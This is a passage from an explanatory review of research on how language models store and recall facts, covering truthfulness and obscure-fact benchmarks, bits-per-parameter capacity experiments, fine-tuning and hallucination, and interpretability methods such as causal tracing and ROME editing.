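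Larger models scored lower on truthfulness partly because of how it was defined. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and small models often gave answers with no content. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful 58% of the time but both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. However, larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where an empty answer wasn't an option.

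Another concern is that Lin and colleagues discarded candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. This left 437 questions biased against that model, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them first. However, they had not screened any questions against GPT-Neo/J, and its larger versions also did worse than its smaller ones. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The larger models had apparently learned more facts and more superstitions from the same text.

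Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than extra parameters. Within months, developers had tested newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better, but the best still fell well short of the 94% scored by a person with internet access. The decline in truthfulness with size was found in models trained mainly to imitate text, so it doesn't show that a larger chat assistant will be less truthful than a smaller one.

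### A ladder of obscure facts

As models improved, older question sets such as SQuAD and TriviaQA became less useful for telling the best models apart. Harder sets replaced them, including SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that leading models are now approaching the maximum score on SimpleQA too.

Li designed a test that would be harder to exhaust. A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened from general rules, as it can the answer to a sum. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, the model needs about 9 bits to pick it out, and those bits have to be in the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2025) reports experiments in which models could store roughly two bits per parameter. A model that answers enough obscure questions must therefore have at least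 a certain number of parameters.

The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, since a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't stored. Another 557 came from Wikidata and are about facts such as founding years. A further 345 are about computer scientists, and the model has to name each scientist's subfield and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other sources.

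The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six "landmark" models answered them correctly. The two smallest were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7.6 billion parameters, and the last was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question went into tier 2 if the second model answered it and the first didn't, into tier 3 if the third answered it and the second didn't, and so on. Tier 7 holds questions that all six missed. A seventh model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. A correct answer earned one point, naming a scientist's subfield without supporting detail earned half a point, and wrong answers and refusals earned nothing. A model's final score is the average of its seven tier scores.

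Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 15.9 × log₁₀ N + constant

N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 4.8. R² is 0.91, so differences in size account for 91% of the variation in scores.

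The slope depends on the mix of questions. A tenfold increase in model size adds about 7 points in tier 1, 30 in tier 4 and 2 in tier 7. The average over all seven tiers is 15.9 points. A test with more questions like those in tier 4 would have shown a steeper slope for the same models.

Some of Li's choices also make the fit look tighter. If a smaller landmark model answered a question and a larger one missed it, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Some of those questions were no doubt faulty, but others may have tested facts that a small model held and a larger one lacked. Li also left out of the fit any models that refused to answer unusually often or that post-training had damaged. SimpleQA provides a check, because its developers didn't sort its questions by the size of the model that could answer them. Across ten open-weight models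 with published SimpleQA scores, the R² between score and model size was 0.90.

### Estimating a model's size from its score

Li also used the line to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. These estimates are rough because the models used to fit the line are scattered around it. An error of 8 points in the score changes the estimated number of parameters by a factor of about three, so Li's 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The uncertainty for a model like GPT-5.5 is wider than this range, because only two of the 93 models used to fit the line were close to a trillion parameters or clearly larger.

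The estimate has also changed a great deal. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by two researchers who post on the forum LessWrong as Sturb and LawrenceC, repeated the analysis and found two problems. At the time, Li subtracted points for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed freely could score below zero on a hard tier. Li's paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores the most, so the fitted line rose less steeply with size, and a high score like GPT-5.5's corresponded to far more parameters. The two researchers also judged about 9% of the questions to be ambiguous or to have wrong official answers. After correcting both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters.

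Li accepted the criticism, explained that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days without outside review, and agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version, which gives the figures above, has no penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. The link between size and score changed much less than the individual estimates did, with R² falling from 0.92 to 0.82 after Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor at zero.

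Refusals distort the estimates further, because a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. It is more likely that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4 to decline when unsure than that the model was much smaller. If size alone explained the drop of 21.5 points, Sonnet 4 would have less than a twentieth of its predecessor's parameters. Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds, but the test can't show how many of the refused questions Sonnet 4 could have answered.

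### References on common and rare topics

The obscure questions in Li's test are hard because few documents state the answers. Some details about famous things are also poorly documented. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. A well-known bridge's name appears in every article about it, but most of those articles don't mention the year it opened.

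*Predictable Confabulations* combines frequency and model size in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record. Matches raised the score and contradictions lowered it, with the most weight on the title and identifier. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier, would score 0.6 out of 1. The researchers multiplied each reference's score by a relevance score, so a real paper on the wrong subject scored little or nothing.

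They fitted the formula to 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every word) with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1.2 million works, about as many as climate change has, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05. σ(−1.05) is about 0.26. The table gives this result and three others.

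| Model size | 1.2 million works | 32 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

On these figures, a model with 405 billion parameters does only slightly better on the rarest topic than one with 8 billion does on climate change. In the formula, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600. Repetition may still matter, though, because S is a poor measure of how often the training text states any particular fact. Most new papers on a topic add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

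The largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers calculate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and shifting the first coefficient up or down by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, changes this estimate to 18 or 65 trillion. All of these figures are far beyond the sizes used to fit the formula, so they show that the model would have to be enormous but are poor estimates of its exact size.

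Some of the smallest models' failures were repetitive. Eight of the nine political science references from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. The smallest Qwen model used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and used "Smith" in every topic. Larger models also gave correct references to less famous work. Correct references from Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion.

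The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05. Differences in training text or fine-tuning could explain this gap, but the researchers had no access to any model's training text. They also let each model choose which references to list, which probably favoured the best-known papers. A test on papers chosen in advance would be harder.

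One of the researchers, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four tested its accuracy and excluded Smith's ratings. SourceVerify's ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it did not approve any reference that the reviewers considered fake. In all 17 of its errors, it failed to confirm a real paper whose reference had at least one wrong detail. These errors would therefore lower the models' scores slightly.

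### Total or active parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's fit, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). This would make sense if facts are spread across all the experts, the separate blocks of parameters that the model selects from. Questions about bridges and chemists may then use different blocks, so the blocks left unused for one question still hold facts needed for another.

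Sturb and LawrenceC found that the gap in R² overstates the advantage of total over active parameters. The active counts mostly lay between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² even when the underlying relationship is just as strong. When they compared errors in predicted size, total parameters had only a modest advantage, with the typical estimate off by a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.69 for active parameters.

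The scholarly references give similar results. In *Predictable Confabulations*, mixture-of-experts models plotted by total parameters follow the same general trend as dense models, with an R² of 0.71 across 28 models. But a mixture-of-experts model seems to score lower than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. GPT-OSS 120B, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, scored 0.14, while the dense Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36. The two also differ in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

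### Newer models of the same size

On many tests, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. Other researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", under which the number of parameters needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If this law applied to factual knowledge, scores on Li's test should rise by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size.

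Li checked this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the data are consistent with no improvement. Published scores on SimpleQA also rose little at a fixed size, by 0.03 points a month, while those on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month.

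Sturb and LawrenceC tested the robustness of this result by allowing for differences between developers, leaving out thinking models and changing the scoring. The trend stayed close to zero each time. This claim has had the most thorough outside check of any in the paper.

Li concludes that factual knowledge can't be compressed the way reasoning skill can. The data rule out progress anywhere near as fast as the Densing Law predicts, but they don't rule out slow progress. The top of the confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, about what a model would gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters. If newer open models refuse more often, their refusals could hide some improvement.

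A model may hold far fewer facts than its weights have room for, so the limit on storage doesn't by itself prove that progress has stopped. T5 gained ten points on TriviaQA from extra training on names and dates, with no new parameters. Developers could presumably do something similar for rare facts, but they may see little reason to use capacity for the founding years of small museums when a search tool can supply them.

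### Cause, and the meaning of a wrong answer

Size and factual recall are strongly associated in these tests, across quiz questions, obscure dates and scholarly references, and across models from many developers. The best evidence that size itself is responsible comes from the older comparisons within BERT and T5, where the developers changed the number of parameters but kept the training text the same. The two 2026 studies cover far more models, but they compare released models, and the larger ones were usually also trained on more text, so neither study can isolate the effect of size. No one varied how often a fact appeared in the training text while holding everything else constant.

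A low score can also result from the prompt rather than from missing knowledge. GPT-3 answered 14.4% of WebQuestions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with several. Its weights didn't change, and the examples didn't contain the answers, so it could answer many of the questions it first missed when given a better prompt. For the 58.5% it still missed, the score doesn't show which facts were absent from the weights and which it could have produced with different wording.

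## Training experiments that control what a model reads

Famous facts appear in more documents than obscure ones, but they also differ in other ways. Questions about them may be simpler, and quiz sites may have printed the same questions with their answers. Tests of finished models can't show which of these differences affects a model's answers. Researchers who control the training text can change how often or in what form a fact appears, train the model again, and see whether its answers change. Some have deleted documents from real web text. Others have invented people and events, so that a model could learn about them only from the experiment's training text.

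### Removing the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) first counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" To do this, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of text, including the collections used to train two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

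The counts are rough. The researchers checked one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful.

Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. Among pairs of names that appeared together in fewer than five documents, the fame of either name alone did not predict accuracy.

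Question difficulty doesn't explain why models do badly on rare facts without any text. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern when the prompt included the right paragraph.

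To test causation, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few, so the deletion could lower accuracy there only slightly.

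The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% deleted, would have shown how much the reduced training mattered. Since the general decline was slight, the missing documents are by far the most likely cause of the large drop on well-documented questions.

More text from other sources may not help much with rare facts. Across five text collections, the document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. Larger models help, but slowly. Extrapolating from BLOOM's results, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters.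 Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, but both figures are far larger than the parameter count of any existing model.

### Measuring stored facts in bits

Nobody knows how many facts C4 contains, so deleting parts of it can't show how many a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li solved this problem by inventing the facts. (Their figure of two bits per parameter was the starting point for the test of obscure facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) They generated short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, such as Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT. A program chose each detail at random, so a model could predict Forger's birthday only by having learned it.

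Random choice also makes the information easy to count. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, which allow about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Each person's attributes therefore carry log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The biographies also give the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds no information.

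The amount a model has stored can then be calculated from its loss, −log₂ p for each word. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on the words that state a person's details and ignored filler such as "received mentorship and guidance":

bits stored per person = 47.6 − loss on the details, in bits

If a model gives every detail a probability of 1, its loss is zero and it has stored all 47.6 bits. If it has learned only the lists of possible values and spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss is 47.6 bits and it has stored nothing about the person. If it has learned everything except the university, its loss is log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and it has stored the other 39.4 bits.

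The full formula adds a term for names, because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With 10 million people, this term is log₂ 16, or 4 bits per person. The model's bits per parameter is the total number of bits for everyone divided by the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and about 500 million parameters, using a slightly modified GPT-2 design. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in the training text, mostly in different words, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Deep and shallow models gave similar results, as did the designs used in Llama and Mistral models. When each fact appeared 100 times, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

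They also tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for each word. After 1,000 exposures, ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter as these models, counting all parameters. This controlled result supports what the comparisons of released models suggested.

### The effect of junk text

Training text from the web also contains much information that nobody will ask about, such as product serial numbers. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The remaining eighth still stated each useful fact 100 times. Capacity for the useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, capacity fell by a factor of 3, and at 1,000 times it fell by a factor of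 1.3.

The same amount of filler did no harm when it instead repeated the biographies of the same thousand people. The damage therefore came from the huge number of rarely repeated facts rather than the extra text itself.

Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned during training that the token marked useful text, without being told. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by putting the website's name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each document.

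### Why another study found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured the storage of random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on these strings and subtracted the remaining loss from the total number of bits in the strings, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. They increased the number of strings until the models could store no more.

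The 3.6-bit figure measures how well a model can continue a string it has seen before, counting every token. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, though their models also had to learn the English sentences around them, which probably explains some of the gap between the two figures. Random strings also contain no facts that a user could ask for, so the 2-bit figure is the better guide to factual knowledge, and the 3.6-bit figure is closer to a measure of raw storage.

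A model's capacity depends only weakly on the numerical precision of its parameters, at least down to 8 bits. When Morris and colleagues stored each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models from 16 bits to 8 with almost no loss of facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half.

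### From bits to a number of facts

Storing a museum's founding year takes about 9 bits if 500 years are equally likely. A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each can hold 16 billion bits, enough for about 1.8 billion founding years.

That is an upper bound on what such a model could hold at this rate. It assumes that the model stores only years, with no room for the museums' names or English grammar, and that the training text states each year about 1,000 times. At 100 times, the rate is 1 bit per parameter, and the model could hold about 900 million years. Junk text in the training data could reduce that by a factor of 20, to about 45 million. That factor is the worst result from much smaller models, so the last figure illustrates how large the effect could be and is not an estimate for any real model.

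Real training text also contains far more than a model can store. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. In their experiments with web text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. Models trained on more text than that stored less about each passage and learned more of the patterns passages share.

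Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models of up to half a billion parameters on real facts from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, but the models could reproduce almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and they kept improving until about 1,000. Developers usually make only about one pass through their pre-training text, so a fact has to recur in many documents to get comparable exposure.

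The models often saved no capacity when facts overlapped. Learning to go from a company to its registration number and from the number back to the company took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The models also saved nothing on facts they could in principle have worked out, such as the difference in longitude between two companies whose longitudes they were also learning. They did save capacity on closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type. The models memorised fewer facts when they were learning another skill, classifying product reviews, at the same time.

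Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorise all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, or about 67 parameters per fact. They extrapolated this estimate from a straight line fitted to models thousands of times smaller, and they don't report testing the line on a larger model. A separate line, fitted to the company facts, correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger than those used to fit it, but that is a much smaller extrapolation.

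### Facts that a model memorises but can't use

A model may store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. In an earlier paper in the same series (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, with the sentences always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

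The model completed the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each detail, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after training on each person's biography 1,350 times. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the models had encoded the facts but couldn't recall them.

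Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the training data contained five biographies of each person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled. It was 41% with five differently worded biographies whose sentences stayed in a fixed order, and 70% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify a person's details from the numbers inside the model as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on a single version of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the whole run of sentences before it, so it didn't find the answer when a question gave only the person's name. When the model had been trained on varied text, the classifier could identify almost every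 detail as soon as the model had processed the name.

Including questions in pre-training did much to prevent the problem, which later fine-tuning could not fix. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training text, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though the text had only one biography of each person. Rewriting the biographies of only some people ("celebrities") also improved answers about everyone else. Web text contains both question pages and many accounts of famous people, which may be why real chatbots do better than the worst of these experiments suggest.

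These results also change how to interpret the capacity figures, because a model can store nearly as many facts as it has room for and still be unable to answer most questions about them. In the later paper, models trained on a single version of each biography still stored almost 2 bits per parameter.

### How facts build up and fade during training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learned individual facts during ordinary pre-training. They resumed training OLMo, an open model, from saved copies with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about imaginary subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, into the usual web text. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. At every step, the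 researchers measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from the passages.

The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. The decline slowed over time, with the model losing about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. If the next exposure came before the gain had faded, the new gain added to what remained. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the remaining gains were similar.

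The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the smaller one. But copies of it saved after 1.5 trillion training tokens gained no more per exposure than copies saved after 170 billion, so longer training mainly provides more exposures.

Chang and colleagues propose that this creates a "learnability threshold", a maximum gap between mentions of a fact. If the gap is longer, the gain from each mention disappears before the next one, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts. They estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting curves, so its exact position is uncertain. It also can't depend on spacing alone, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiments, repetitive filler spread the useful facts just as far apart as random filler did but caused no loss. What the model has to learn between mentions seems to matter as well.

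In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a small model, with 44 million parameters in its main version, as it learned invented biographies from the beginning. It first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Its predictions then stopped improving for a long time before it began to connect particular people with their details. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, and the researchers got the best results by training on a small group first and adding everyone else later.

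The model began to hallucinate when it began to learn about the individuals in its training text. Before then, it spread its probability over all the common answers when given an unfamiliar name. Afterwards, it favoured particular wrong answers about people it had never encountered, though with less confidence than it had about people it had been trained on.

### Adding facts through fine-tuning

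Updating a finished model by fine-tuning it on new facts can make it lose old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about new invented people, it lost much of what it had stored about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training text helped it recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

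Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the problem in a commercial-scale model, Google's PaLM 2-S, with real facts from Wikidata. To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and for each set they collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, as happened for 36% of the facts.

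They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell. A simple formula describes the pattern (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half of the set is known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both halves.

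The damage extended to facts the model had known reliably. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned one version on unknown facts alone and tested it on questions that the original model had answered correctly with all ten sets of examples. It answered 95.6% of these questions correctly if they stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, but only 55.8% if they continued until it had learned the whole fine-tuning set. The test gave no credit for declining to answer, so some of the errors may be less like confident inventions than the word "hallucination" implies.

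There are several possible explanations for why fine-tuning on new facts can lead to hallucinations. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier researchers found that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce that fact even in unrelated contexts, so it may give it as the answer to the wrong questions. Others found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in the fine-tuning examples that contained facts they didn't know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) extends this research with a mathematical law of forgetting.

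Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early, because the model learns the known examples first. Removing the unknown examples also works. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, accuracy at the best stopping point hardly changed, and training past that point did little damage.

### Small models and artificial text

The most precise of these results come from the smallest models. Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity in models with up to about half a billion parameters, while current models can have over a trillion. One reason for using small models is the amount of training text that larger ones need. The biographies in their experiments averaged about 80 tokens, and filling an 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter would take biographies of roughly 340 million people. Stating every fact 1,000 times would then require about 27 trillion tokens, more than Meta used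 to train Llama 3.

Invented biographies also leave out much of what makes real facts difficult or easy. Their details are independent of one another, whereas a real person's name gives clues to their country, and a company's name may reveal its location. Lu and colleagues found that models could sometimes work out where a company they had never seen was located from the region in its name. Real documents also contradict one another and go out of date, and a fact may appear in a thousand articles on one subject and nowhere else.

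The experiments closest to real use, with PaLM 2-S, OLMo and C4, support the broader conclusions about repetition, forgetting and fine-tuning, but none of them measured bits per parameter. Larger released models score higher, which is consistent with a capacity limit. These scores can't confirm the figure of 2 bits per parameter, because outsiders rarely know how often the training text stated each fact.

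## Tracing a fact inside the network

A measure of capacity doesn't show which weights hold a particular fact, or how a model gets from a question to its answer. To find out, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability change numbers partway through a trained model's calculation and see what happens to the answer. Most of their experiments on facts use short statements with the end missing, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ...". Here the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is its location, and the attribute the model has to supply is Seattle.

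The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each level, an attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the token's vector, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector.

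### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each one works as a set of paired keys and values. If x is the vector that enters the layer, the output is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ..., where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

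K and V are two tables of weights. Each row of K is a key, kᵢ, and the matching row of V is its value, vᵢ. The product x·kᵢ is large when the incoming vector x resembles the key, and the function f typically turns negative results into zero. Each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value makes certain next words more probable, in proportion to how well the text fits the pattern. In one illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value raises the probability of "while".

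The researchers tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, though a pattern counted if it occurred in just three of the 25 passages. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while those in upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

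The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's strongest passage at most 3.5% of the time. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values didn't match. A typical passage also activated hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual pair. A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single pair.

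*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) nevertheless looked for facts at the level of individual neurons, meaning the coefficients mᵢ. It reports that suppressing or amplifying selected neurons changed how strongly a model expressed the corresponding fact. This shows that those neurons influence the answer, but others may too.

A newer account, *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), separates two jobs that feed-forward layers do. In its idealised example, the layers first combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single feature for the person, then add associated facts such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed fact-storing layers directly from a formula. These layers worked inside transformers and needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number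 of facts. This shows that feed-forward layers can store facts very efficiently, but trained models may arrange their facts differently.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find which internal vectors matter for a fact. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal prompt, and the researchers save its internal vectors. In a version of the Space Needle example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
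2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, such as the one for the last token of "Needle" in a middle layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The vector's effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.5, that vector would carry much of the information the model needed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is.

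Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring only what the feed-forward layers contributed at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

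The vectors just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, because the model has nearly finished its calculation by then. The large effect at the end of the subject's name was surprising, because the model had not yet processed the words that asked for a location.

In a further test, the researchers restored a vector in a low layer but kept the later feed-forward layers corrupted, and the restored vector lost its effect. Apparently, the low layers had passed on the subject's identity and the middle feed-forward layers had used it to supply the fact. However, tracing isn't precise enough to pick out one layer, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together (ten in Hase and colleagues' example).

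### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

If the middle feed-forward layers supply the fact, changing one of them should change the answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which alters a single table of weights, W. This is the table of values in one feed-forward layer, with its rows and columns swapped. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME works as follows:

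1. It finds a key for the subject, k\*, by running the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averaging the layer's neuron activations at the last token.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't turn into something else.
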